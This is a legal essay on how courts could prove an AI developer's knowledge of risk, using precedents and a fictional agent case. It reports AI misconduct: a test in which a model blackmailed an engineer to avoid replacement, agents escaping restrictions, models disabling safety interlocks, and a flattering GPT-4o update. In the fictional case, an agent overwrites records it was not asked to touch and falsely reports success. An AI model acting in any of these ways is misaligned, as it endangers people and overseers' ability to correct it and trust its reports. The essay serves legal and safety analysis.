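Whether a statute requires negligence or recklessness, whoever brings the case has to prove it from records and testimony. Frontier developers already keep many such records, and Illinois's audits and incident reports will add to them from 2027. The older cases suggest five questions to ask about these records: how specific the known risk was, who knew of it, when they knew, what precaution was available, and whether the failure to take it caused the harm.

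| Case | Risk known beforehand | Who knew | When | Precaution available | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Indiana | Tank failures in crash tests, mostly kept from the jury | Engineers and two vice presidents, on the California evidence | Years before the 41 days on trial | Warning owners | Disputed; Ford acquitted |
| Ford, California | The same tests | The same people | Before the car's sale | Parts costing $15.30 a car | Proved to the jury |
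| PG&E | Poor inspection of an old line | No individual identified | Over many years | Close inspection | Admitted in the plea |
| P&O | Ships sailing with open doors | Captains and some managers, each knowing part | From 1983 | Indicator lights | Case stopped first |
| ThyssenKrupp | Frequent small fires, and a big one in Germany | The chief executive | From 2006 | Cleaning, better extinguishers | Proved for these, but not for the postponed fire system |
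| Air France and Airbus | Repeated sensor failures | Both companies | Mainly 2008–09 | Training, a cockpit message | Rejected in 2023, accepted in 2026, under appeal |
| Uber | Operators using phones | Unnamed managers | Up to 11 months before | A second operator | Uber never tried |
| Tesla, Miami | Earlier Autopilot crashes | Not specified by the jury | Before the 2019 crash | Limits on roads, a driver camera | Proved to the jury, under appeal |
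| OpenAI, Raine suit (alleged) | Flagged talk of self-harm | Unclear whether staff read the flags | Before April 2025 | Human review | Undecided |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face (its own account) | Agents escaping restrictions | Responders and an internal team | From late May 2026 | Stopping the tests | Agents' role admitted, no ruling |

In almost every case somebody had seen the same kind of failure before and a fairly cheap precaution was available, but neither fact was enough to decide the outcome. The charges against PG&E and the two companies in Paris did not require awareness, so it mattered little that nobody had put all the warnings together. The Pinto plaintiffs in California had to prove conscious disregard, and they could connect particular crash tests to two vice presidents who had a say in the design. The weak point in the case against P&O was proving who knew, while in Indiana's case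 it was timing.

These cases are famous and have unusually full records, so they cannot show how often such claims succeed. But they suggest that the most valuable document is one that reports a specific result to a named senior person before a decision.

### What a developer's records can prove

A system card is often the best public evidence of how specifically a developer understood a risk. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. If Opus 4 later blackmailed a real person, Anthropic could not claim that it had never considered the possibility. But the testers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options,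 so the figure does not show how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

Lawyers would look to incident logs for dates. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives dates for the earlier alerts, but OpenAI wrote it afterwards, so a court would want the original alerts, a list of who received them and any replies.

Courts would also need to know the dates of test results, because later results don't prove earlier knowledge. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real project, the results could prove only what the institute and Anthropic knew from then on.

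Records of release decisions can show what the people in charge had heard. In May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, about a GPT-4o update it had just withdrawn for flattering users. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The account shows that the company weighed a concern and overrode it, but not that anyone foresaw a death, because the testers had reported an odd manner rather than a danger.

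Safety frameworks, in which developers set thresholds for extra precautions, are mostly evidence of what a company could have done. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it applied stricter safeguards against help with weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. This is evidence that Anthropic took care and that the precaution was feasible, but not that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI ever used that clause, the record of the decision, unlike the clause itself, would show that the company knew it was lowering a precaution and why.

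The value of a staff warning as evidence of foresight depends on its contents. Robbie Miller's email about Uber's cars described a pattern of accidents, whereas the alleged request for more time to test GPT-4o would show only a gap in the testing. The Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If the state proved that, it would still have to show what he had read about each feature.

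Executives' public statements are better evidence of how a company expected people to use a model than of what the company knew about the model's faults. According to Florida's complaint, Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A plaintiff could quote that to a jury if OpenAI argued that users should have checked the model's answers.

None of these records can prove causation in a particular case, which takes the log of the session itself.

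### Warnings about AI and faults in a model

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement would prove very little if a plaintiff offered it as evidence in the warehouse case, because someone who fears that future systems could end civilisation may not know that the current one switches off safety interlocks. Likewise, car executives know that cars kill people every day, but no court treats this as knowledge of a defective fuel tank.

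General warnings carry more weight on foreseeability. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that American courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's misuse of its product was unforeseeable. They expect developers' own warnings about serious misuse to make that defence harder. Such warnings help a negligence claim most when the harm is the kind the developer warned about. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, its developer could not easily call this unforeseeable after warning about it for years.

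A developer may know that its last three models bypassed safety interlocks when working under time pressure, but not have tested the new one. That knowledge falls between a general warning and a measured fault. A court could fairly ask whether a manager could have used the information to decide what to look for or what to change. Knowledge of the earlier bypasses would meet that test even if nobody had yet measured the rate in the new model, whereas a warning that "AI may be catastrophic" would not.

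### Pooling what employees knew

In a large company, the important facts may be spread among people who never compare them. Suppose a tester knows that the model disables interlocks, and a sales manager knows that warehouses are connecting it to conveyors with people nearby. Neither realises that somebody could die. A prosecutor might argue that the company knew of the danger because its employees, taken together, knew of it.

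The main precedent is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 federal appeal. A customer repeatedly presented several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report such withdrawals but did not. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". According to the opinion on OpenJurist, the appeal judges approved this instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing up its knowledge.

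The judge did not let the jury convict on pooled knowledge alone, however. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, either because an employee did so or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. According to testimony, a head teller knew a withdrawal was reportable and chose not to report it because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the appeal court seems to have relied on the teller's intent after all. They are defence lawyers, but the court's opinion largely supports their reading.

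Other courts have been warier. In a 2010 civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) calls "scraps of innocent knowledge". In PG&E's prosecution over the San Bruno explosion, a judge allowed charges to stand after prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. But Nyquist and colleagues report that by the end of the trial he had told the jury that PG&E acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

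Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, quoted in NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, objected in 1997 that pooling employees' knowledge "could in fact punish a company for its negligence". They are right when the charge is recklessness, because if neither the tester nor the sales manager saw the danger, nobody consciously disregarded it, however complete the company's files were. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott would instead ask whether a company had built systems able to gather and act on the information the law requires. That question is sensible, but it comes close to asking whether the company was negligent.

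Pooling employees' knowledge works better when a statute gives a company a specific duty, such as filing a report. The cases that the PG&E judge relied on involved such duties and facts suggesting that the companies had deliberately ignored them. Illinois's requirement that developers report incidents would fit, although its penalties are civil. The US Justice Department has lost interest in the theory. Two of its senior officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual. State prosecutors, who bring most homicide cases, do not have to follow that policy.

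California's civil courts have been more flexible about punitive damages. Petrin cites *Romo v. Ford* (2002), a case about a Bronco that rolled over and killed three members of a family. The state appeal court held that plaintiffs had to show that people with authority in the company had consciously disregarded safety, but that the jury could infer this without proof that a particular officer or committee had acted with malice on a particular date. The US Supreme Court later made the state court reconsider the punitive award, which fell from $290 million to about $24 million.

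### Choosing not to find out

A company that suspects a fault may choose not to confirm it, which lawyers call wilful blindness. The leading American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's fryer for the American market. It used a model sold overseas, which its chief executive knew was unlikely to carry American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the fryer was a copy.

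The justices treated wilful blindness as knowledge of the patent. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so ignoring a known risk is not enough. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

An AI developer might treat outside testers as Pentalpha treated its lawyer, by withholding the results that worried its own staff and then publishing the testers' reassuring report. A plaintiff would need evidence of why the developer withheld those results, since a short deadline or a small budget can also limit what testers are told or asked to examine.

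Wilful blindness matters much less for recklessness than for offences that require knowledge, such as the computer crimes that California's prosecutors might consider after the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who believes that a model very probably has a lethal fault is already aware of a substantial risk, so releasing it without a good reason is reckless whether or not they avoided confirming the fault.

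### The examination that never took place

The English decision in *R v Rose* concerns a defendant who suspected nothing. In February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist at a Boots shop in Ipswich, tested the eyes of seven-year-old Vincent Barker and recorded no concerns. He died five months later from a build-up of fluid in his brain. According to the Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), the law required her to examine the back of his eyes, and surgeons could have treated him if she had found the swelling there. The shop's computer held photographs, taken on the morning of the test, that an expert said would have led any competent optometrist to refer him urgently.

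The summary in *Rose v Regina* explains that the judges assumed Rose had been negligent but quashed her conviction because a jury must judge foreseeability at the moment of the breach. AOP's *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017) reports that they worried about convicting professionals of manslaughter for every missed routine test that would have revealed a fatal illness.

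The photographs in Rose's case already existed, so the decision may protect defendants who failed to look at existing evidence as well as those who skipped a test. An AI manager who never opened a log on the company's own server could argue that he was in the same position as Rose.

Two later appeals show how far the rule extends. Mohammed Kuddus owned and cooked at a takeaway whose food caused a 15-year-old girl's fatal allergic reaction. Her order had included the words "Nuts, prawns", which his colleague saw but Kuddus did not. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal because the trial judge had directed the jury as though Kuddus knew of the allergy, according to Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas [2019] EWCA Crim 837*. In effect, the court declined to attribute his colleague's knowledge to him. The judgment, which Crimeline (2019) reproduces, also quotes an earlier ruling that being unable to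 rule out a danger is different from facing a serious risk of death. A developer could use that distinction if it had adopted safeguards only because it could not rule out some dangerous ability.

Andrew Winterton, a site manager, was convicted after a trench more than two metres deep collapsed and killed a labourer. On appeal, he relied on *Rose* to argue that he had not known of the danger. According to 2 Hare Court's *Case Commentary*, the judges upheld his conviction because the danger could be seen without any investigation. He had walked past the trench daily, and it was bound to collapse at some point. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads *Rose* as requiring a risk that was obvious to the defendant rather than one that should have been. *Winterton* suggests that this goes slightly too far, since a defendant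 who misses a plainly visible risk can still be guilty.

That exception may cover a good deal of industrial AI. The barrister Chris Gillespie (2017) observed that failures such as leaving a machine unguarded often create a risk of death that is obvious without further inquiry. A jury might say the same of a developer that sold an untested model to control conveyors.

*Rose* also concerns manslaughter by individuals. Under the 2007 Act on corporate manslaughter, liability depends on how far an organisation fell below what could reasonably be expected of it, with no separate requirement that the risk of death was obvious. A company whose managers arranged for nobody to look at the test logs could therefore be guilty even if *Rose* protected each manager. No court has decided how much of *Rose* applies to the Act.

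### Whether skipping the test pays

The warehouse developer would be safer from the most serious charges if it had never run the test that exposed its model's habit of switching off interlocks, nobody there had suspected the habit, and earlier models had not shown it. An American prosecutor could not then prove conscious disregard, *Global-Tech* would not apply because nobody believed a fault was probable, and *Rose* would probably protect the managers in England.

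That protection disappears if the head of testing writes, "It will probably fail, so let's not run it." The message proves that he was aware of the risk and avoided confirming it. A court could find recklessness from his awareness alone, and it might treat his suspicion as knowledge because he avoided the test.

More often, a manager will think a fault is possible but skip the test for it because the release is a week away. He may be reckless if the fault could kill someone and the test would take two days. He is not wilfully blind, because he does not consider the fault highly probable and is not skipping the test to remain ignorant.

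Skipping a test gains the developer nothing in an ordinary negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat departures from the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and the developer would also have no test results to defend itself with. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Jurors who heard that a developer had such a habit would probably give little weight to its claim that it didn't know about a risk.

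Not testing can therefore help a developer only if it is honestly unaware of the danger, and mainly against criminal charges and punitive damages. Few frontier developers could now claim to be unaware that models can evade restrictions, because they have published so much about it. Even after Rose won her appeal, her professional regulator suspended her, according to CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal*.

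### Getting hold of the records

An American plaintiff obtains a company's records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and can question its staff under oath. Judges limit requests that are out of proportion to the case, and can order the plaintiff's lawyers to keep trade secrets or dangerous technical details confidential. They still allow very large requests. In late 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. Plaintiffs can also obtain private notes. According to a press report cited in Florida's complaint, OpenAI's president had to read entries from his diary to a jury in May 2026, though these were about money rather than safety.

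Prosecutors can demand documents earlier, through a grand jury or a search warrant. An American company cannot refuse by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to people.

A developer can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended attorney-client privilege to what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but not to the underlying facts. If a tester emails the developer's lawyer about how a model behaved, the developer can withhold the email, but the tester must still describe that behavior if asked under oath. Sending a routine test report to the legal department does not make the report privileged.

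Reports written after an accident are harder to classify because they usually serve several purposes. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm commissioned a report from security consultants. A federal judge ordered the bank to disclose it in 2020, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without the lawsuits. English judges apply a similar test. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered disclosure of an internal report on a fatal train collision because preparing for litigation had not been its main purpose. Under either test, a developer would often have to disclose its review of a dangerous incident, because its engineers need the review to repair the model.

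Companies have also asked for a privilege to protect honest self-criticism, arguing that they will stop looking for faults if plaintiffs can read the results. A federal appeals court rejected the privilege for routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to prevent accidents. That seems right for a shipping line, which has to satisfy insurers and inspectors, but it is less certain for a developer whose most worrying tests are voluntary.

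A developer that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records. If it loses some through carelessness, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. The judge can also tell jurors to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side.

### What a jury would hear

A system card is easy to use against the company that published it because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. The rule usually doesn't exclude what employees wrote about their work while they held the job, either. A former employee who wrote a critical essay after resigning would normally have to testify. But a lawyer can show jurors almost any warning that reached a manager in time if the aim is to prove that the manager received it, rather than that it was true.

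Federal Rule of Evidence 407 keeps later repairs from the jury as proof of negligence or a defect, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But it covers only changes made after the injury in the case, so a filter that a developer added after a first death and before a second is admissible in a lawsuit over the second. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule does not cover the investigation that led to a repair. It also does not cover a failure to act. In the Bank of New England case, jurors heard how little the bank had done after investigators told it that the withdrawals were reportable.

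California's courts are even more willing to admit evidence of later repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed it in strict liability claims. The Raines' claims include strict liability, so their lawyers may be able to tell a jury about the parental controls that OpenAI has since added to ChatGPT.

Expert witnesses would have to explain whether a test predicts what a model does in use. Under Federal Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on reliable methods. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of experts who had linked an electrician's lung cancer to chemicals at work. They had relied partly on studies in which baby mice developed tumours after huge doses. A developer would likewise argue that its strangest tests were too unlike ordinary use to support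 the expert's conclusions. The plaintiff's expert would have to show that the tested model was the version sold, that it had similar tools and instructions, and that it had not behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. Customer reports of the same behaviour would help the plaintiff a great deal.

When the question is foresight, a test that predicts poorly can still prove what managers believed, provided they took it seriously. A developer that approved a release because its tests looked good will also find it hard to argue to a jury that the one bad result meant nothing.

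### The published warning as a defence

Publishing the interlock fault in a system card would practically prove that the developer was aware of the risk, but it may also help to show that taking the risk was justified. The plaintiff would argue that the developer knew exactly what was wrong and sold the model anyway. The developer would reply that it had behaved responsibly by looking for the fault and disclosing it. Both can be right, because awareness of a risk and justification for taking it are separate parts of recklessness.

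How much a published warning helps the developer depends on who could act on it. A warehouse manager is unlikely to read a system card, which may run to hundreds of pages and is written largely for other specialists. A notice telling every customer that runs machinery to fit a physical cut-off would be much better evidence of care. American product law generally does not accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available. If a simple block on commands to the interlock would have worked, publishing the fault without adding the block could make the developer look worse.

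Advertising can undercut a warning. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements present ChatGPT as able to do nearly anything, including help manage people's health, without mentioning that it can be wrong. A jury that saw such advertisements alongside a system card that carefully described the risk might conclude that the company understood the risk and hid it from the people most likely to be hurt.

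Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure, citing interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear operators. That is plausible if the company acts on what it writes down, but if it does not, the same documents would supply most of the plaintiff's case. Keeping quiet is still the worse choice for a developer that has already found a fault, because its test records would probably emerge in discovery anyway, and it would then have to explain why it released the system and why it said nothing about the fault.

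## A worked case of releasing a model with a measured alignment failure

Developers often record a fault as a rate, which can look harmless or alarming depending on how many uses one counts. The following case and its numbers are fictional.

A developer has built an agent that does office work inside its customers' software. In tests, when a record blocks its task, the agent sometimes overwrites the record without being asked and reports success. This happens in 1 of 50,000 sessions. The developer expects 2 million sessions a day, and so about 40 overwrites a day. Most will spoil an invoice or a calendar entry. The testers estimate that 1 in 10,000 overwrites will endanger a life, for instance by changing a dose in a pharmacy's files, so they expect a life-threatening overwrite about every 250 days.

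A fix would delay the release by two weeks. The senior managers in charge read all this, release the agent on schedule and leave the fix for the next version, a year away. On the hundredth day a patient dies of an overdose, and the session log shows that the agent had changed the dose.

### From one session to a year

Suppose that one in five life-endangering events causes a death, so the developer should expect a death about every three and a half years. If *n* is the number of events expected in a period, and the events happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n).

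| How long the fault remains | Chance of at least one life-endangering event | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Two weeks | 5% | 1% |
| One year | 77% | 25% |
| Five years | Over 99.9% | 77% |

These figures are less certain than they look, because a test of 500,000 sessions would produce only about ten overwrites, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the measured rate. Almost certainly none of the ten would endanger anyone, so the testers had to estimate the dangerous share from the kinds of records that customers keep.

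Developers can forecast a model's behaviour beyond the scale of their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted rare behaviours, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A forecast of that range based on 500,000 sessions would cover 500 million, or 250 days of use. The forecast would prove foresight only if the managers had seen it and taken it seriously. If nobody made one, the method's existence could help prove negligence.

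### Six legal tests

Senior managers read the figures, and the log proves what the agent did, so the prosecution avoids the attribution problems that defeated the case against P&O. In each legal system, the case would probably focus on a different remaining element.

| Test | Element most likely to decide the case | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, reckless manslaughter | Whether the risk was substantial | A jury could convict |
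| British 2007 Act, corporate manslaughter | Whether the breach was gross | A jury could convict the company |
| Italy, intentional homicide | Whether the managers accepted a death | Negligent homicide instead |
| France, involuntary manslaughter | Whether the link between the missing fix and the death is certain | Conviction, if the fix would have stopped this overwrite |
| Florida, punitive damages | Whether death or great bodily injury was likely | Depends on whether the judge counts one session or all of them |
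| Canada, section 39 of the bill that lapsed in 2025 | Whether serious harm was likely | Conviction, if "use" meant use by all customers |

A British jury could compare the release with official guidance. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A person exposed to one of the agent's sessions every day would face a risk of about one in 7 million. But the regulator still expects companies to take any further precautions that are reasonably practicable, and a two-week delay to a product that will run for years is probably one of them.

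An Italian court would probably believe that the managers would have waited had they been sure a patient would die, unless the minutes showed they had accepted a 25 percent chance of a death to keep the launch date.

In France, if the fix had stopped only some of the overwrites in tests, the prosecution would need to prove another fault, such as a failure to warn pharmacies.

As in Florida's suit over ChatGPT, the American and Canadian results depend on whether a court measures the risk in one session or across all sessions.

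### Whether small risks add up

Some of the most useful guidance on how likely a harm must be for conduct to count as reckless comes from *People v. Hall* (2000), a Colorado Supreme Court case about a skiing death. In April 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, lost control while skiing fast down a slope at Vail and killed another skier, Allen Cobb. Two lower courts dismissed the manslaughter charge, one of them because Hall's skiing did not have more than a 50 percent chance of killing someone. The state supreme court sent the case to trial, holding that a risk well below 50 percent can be substantial if the harm is grave enough. It gave the example of pointing a revolver with one bullet at someone's head and pulling the trigger.

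The odds in that example are one in six, far higher than 1 in 2.5 billion. Two other parts of the opinion would help a prosecutor more. The justices wrote that a court must not describe conduct so generally that the description leaves out what made the conduct dangerous. "Installing a heater" is usually safe, but wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit is not. By the same reasoning, a court should look at the decision to release an agent with a known fault into 2 million sessions a day, since no manager made a separate decision about the pharmacy's session.

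The justices also held that the risk need not threaten a particular person. They relied on an earlier case in which a drunk driver disregarded the risk that any of the cars on the road that night might contain children. This reasoning already involves adding up the risk across many cars.

Adding up the sessions seems to punish a company for its size, which gives the defence a serious reply. If a hundred small developers shared the same business, each would handle 20,000 sessions a day and have about a 0.3 percent chance of causing a death in a year. Patients would be no safer, but perhaps none of the hundred would be reckless, while the single large developer could be.

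This objection is much weaker when a court weighs the risk against the reasons for taking it, because the benefits add up too. A company with a thousand buses will have more fatal accidents than a company with one, but it also carries far more passengers. Size matters mainly when the cost of a precaution does not grow with use. If the fix takes $1 million of engineers' time, the large developer gets a hundred times as much safety for the money as a small one.

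A court could still treat "substantial" as a separate requirement. Kenneth Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), points out that the Code leaves this unclear. The word might set a fixed minimum risk, such as 5 percent, whatever the defendant's reasons. Or the minimum might fall as the harm becomes graver or the conduct harder to justify, so that a 1 percent risk of death could be enough. The Code's official commentary mostly suggests a fixed minimum, but one footnote allows for smaller risks "if there is no pretense of any justification".

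The 25 percent risk of a death that the managers took over a year would meet either test. If they had planned to install the fix two weeks after the launch, the risk would have been about 1 percent, and the case could depend on the meaning of "substantial".

Simons suggests dropping the word "substantial" and asking only whether the risk was unjustified. He cites the legal theorist Larry Alexander's example of someone who uses a Russian roulette machine on an unwilling victim, which seems reckless even if the machine hardly ever fires. But the word also protects people from prosecution over trivial risks. In *Retributivism Refined*, Simons describes how a critic might object that punishing every unjustified risk, however tiny, could make a criminal of a man who strolls through a crowd. The flexible minimum handles both examples better because it can account for the reason for the risk without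 ignoring its size.

### Knowing that somebody will die

If more people used the agent, the managers might seem guilty of something worse than recklessness, even though the agent would be no more dangerous in any one session and the managers would care no less about patients. With 20 million sessions a day, the chance of at least one death would reach 99 percent in about 19 months. That may amount to the practical certainty that makes a killing murder under the Code.

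Simons addressed this problem in a later article, *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Someone has statistical knowledge when he knows that a large activity will kill some unidentified person. Simons argues that he is ordinarily much less to blame than someone who knows that a single act will kill a particular victim, even if both are equally certain of a death. Tunnel builders and carmakers have statistical knowledge and are often not even negligent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* takes a similar view in civil law. Its commentary would limit knowledge to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular victim or someone in a small, local group.

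This is a good reason not to charge the managers with murder, but they could still be guilty of recklessness. A careful tunnel builder is innocent, even though some danger remains, because he has taken every reasonable precaution. The managers skipped a precaution that would have taken two weeks. Their statistical knowledge makes it easy to prove they knew about the risk, so the trial would mostly be about whether they had a good enough reason to take it.

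### When the agent also saves lives

Suppose the agent also catches prescription errors and so saves one life a month. In a year it would save 12 people and kill 0.3 on average. That net benefit is not a complete defence, because the managers had options other than releasing this agent or having no agent.

| Choice | Expected lives lost in the first year through delay or the fault |
|---|---|
| Wait two weeks and release with the fix | 0.46 |
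| Release now and fix the fault after a year | 0.29 |
| Release now and install the fix after two weeks | 0.01 |

On these figures, releasing the agent on schedule was better than waiting. But the managers cannot justify leaving the fault in place for the rest of the year because, unlike the surgeon in the Code's example, they could have avoided most of the risk and kept nearly all the benefit.

Courts also require the benefit to be a reason for taking the particular risk. They do not simply subtract deaths from lives saved, so a surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients can still be guilty of manslaughter if he operates on the next one drunk.

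### Changing one fact at a time

If only a junior researcher had seen the figures, the charge of reckless manslaughter would probably fail, because the managers who released the agent did not know of the danger and the researcher did not release it. The Canadian offence and the Italian charge of intentional homicide would fail for the same reason. A British jury could still blame senior managers for a release process in which such figures never reached them, and a French court might find a similar fault. In Florida, the family could argue that the managers should have known of the danger.

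A developer that never ran the test would be in much the same position as one that ran a small test. A test of 5,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of showing no overwrites, so the managers could honestly believe that the agent was safe. At most, the prosecution could prove that they were negligent to start running 2 million sessions a day when they had tested so few.

The launch would then expose the fault anyway. By the hundredth day the agent would have overwritten about 4,000 records, and some customers would surely have complained. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a prudent developer must act on the knowledge its own systems generate. If the managers had heard the complaints, a prosecutor could charge them over their decision to keep the agent running.

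Suppose the managers expected a monitoring system to catch 95 percent of overwrites before they did any harm. Two a day would get through, and the chance of a death within a year would fall to about 1.5 percent. If the managers had good evidence for the 95 percent catch rate, they would probably not be reckless.

Courts have disagreed about defendants who badly underestimate a risk. Simons cites a 1975 New York case in which a man who believed he had special powers put three knives and a hatchet into another person's chest. The court held that the jury should have been allowed to convict him of negligent homicide, because he might not have perceived the danger. In Texas, however, judges upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a fatal quick-draw contest with a loaded gun, and apparently considered it irrelevant whether the defendant thought the risk was minimal.

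A prosecutor should also find out which overwrites the monitoring system misses, because a changed dose may look like ordinary editing. Even if the system catches 95 percent of all overwrites, the chance of a death within a year is still about 14 percent if it catches only half of the dangerous ones.

The user's part in the death could also matter. If a pharmacist had told the agent to clear whatever was blocking her order, the developer might blame her. That argument would probably fail, because she had not chosen to change a dose and the agent had not told her it was changing one. If she had asked for the change in order to poison the patient, the developer could argue much more plausibly that her choice had broken the chain of causation. The test results would also be much weaker evidence in that case, because they measured how often the agent does harm unasked, not how often it obeys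 a harmful request.

### A very small chance of mass death

Now suppose that nobody had found the overwrites, and that the managers knew only of an internal estimate, based on expert opinion, that the release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that would kill a million people. This knowledge would not make them reckless about the patient's death, because the estimate was not about altered doses.

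If the catastrophe happened, the estimate would matter a great deal, because it implies 100 expected deaths, more than 300 times the yearly figure for the overwrites. *Hall* supports giving weight to the size of the harm, and safety regulators already do so. Under the British guidance, an accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. A developer that released three such models in a year would exceed that limit and would be risking a far larger catastrophe.

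But the result depends almost entirely on a guess. If another expert put the chance at 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths would fall from 100 to 0.1, and no test could settle which expert was right. The developer could offer a similar guess about benefits, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model leads to a cure that saves 10 million people. Almost any new technology could conceivably lead to disaster, so a court that counted every such estimate would have no obvious place to stop.

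A sensible compromise would be to count a small chance of mass death toward recklessness when the developer knows how the catastrophe could happen and what would make it less likely. If tests showed that a model gave real help with making a pathogen, and the developer chose not to use an available filter, even a low probability of mass death could make the release reckless. The developer's general estimate of catastrophic risk would justify further investigation but would be a poor basis for a conviction.

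Prosecutors would find it hard to act before anyone died. In *People v. Griego* (2018), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected charges of attempted reckless manslaughter against a man police had twice caught driving drunk. Prosecutors had not proved that he had endangered any discernible person, and a danger to the public at large was not enough. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, almost any drunk driver could face the same felony charge. The ruling would probably have blocked a charge of attempted reckless manslaughter over the overwrites before the patient died. It would not protect the developer after the death, because it concerned Colorado's law of attempts.

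*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for offences that do not require a guilty mind when AI agents cause risks to society as a whole. It compares them with the strict liability of manufacturers whose chemicals get into waterways. Such offences would spare prosecutors from proving what managers thought of an estimate, but a legislature would still have to decide how large a risk is too large.

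### Would a jury convict the managers?

On the original facts, the prosecutor would start by pointing out that the managers knew of a danger to life that would grow every day, and left it in place for a year to save the two weeks a fix would have taken. Their sincere belief that the launch date was worth the risk would be no defence. Simons reads the Code as requiring awareness that the risk is substantial, but not awareness that it is unjustifiable.

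The managers may also have had a cheaper option. Suppose that pharmacies and hospitals held all the dangerous records but accounted for only 1 percent of sessions. The developer could have withheld the agent from those customers until the fix was ready. Johnson argues in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* that courts should judge probability from the circumstances the defendant knew. Managers who knew which customers were pharmacies or hospitals would have known that the risk there was a hundred times the average.

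The defence would answer that nobody had told the managers where the limit was. Paul Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises codes based on the Model Penal Code for defining when a person is to blame for taking a risk without stating in advance which risks the law prohibits. Any product with millions of daily users may eventually contribute to a death. The prosecutor also had a failure rate to multiply only because this developer had tested half a million sessions, and a careless competitor with a worse agent might not have measured one.

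The prosecution has the better case, mainly because the fix was ready so soon and the managers delayed it for so long. The defence would have the better case if the fix had needed two years of research, or if the managers had installed it two weeks after launch.

Jurors might still be reluctant to convict people of manslaughter over an activity they value. Pique Newsmagazine's *Ski industry takes note of conviction* reports that everyone on Hall's jury skied or snowboarded. They found him guilty of criminally negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reports that he was sentenced to 90 days in jail and three years' probation. The Code would allow the same compromise in the managers' trial, because proof of recklessness also satisfies a charge that requires only negligence.
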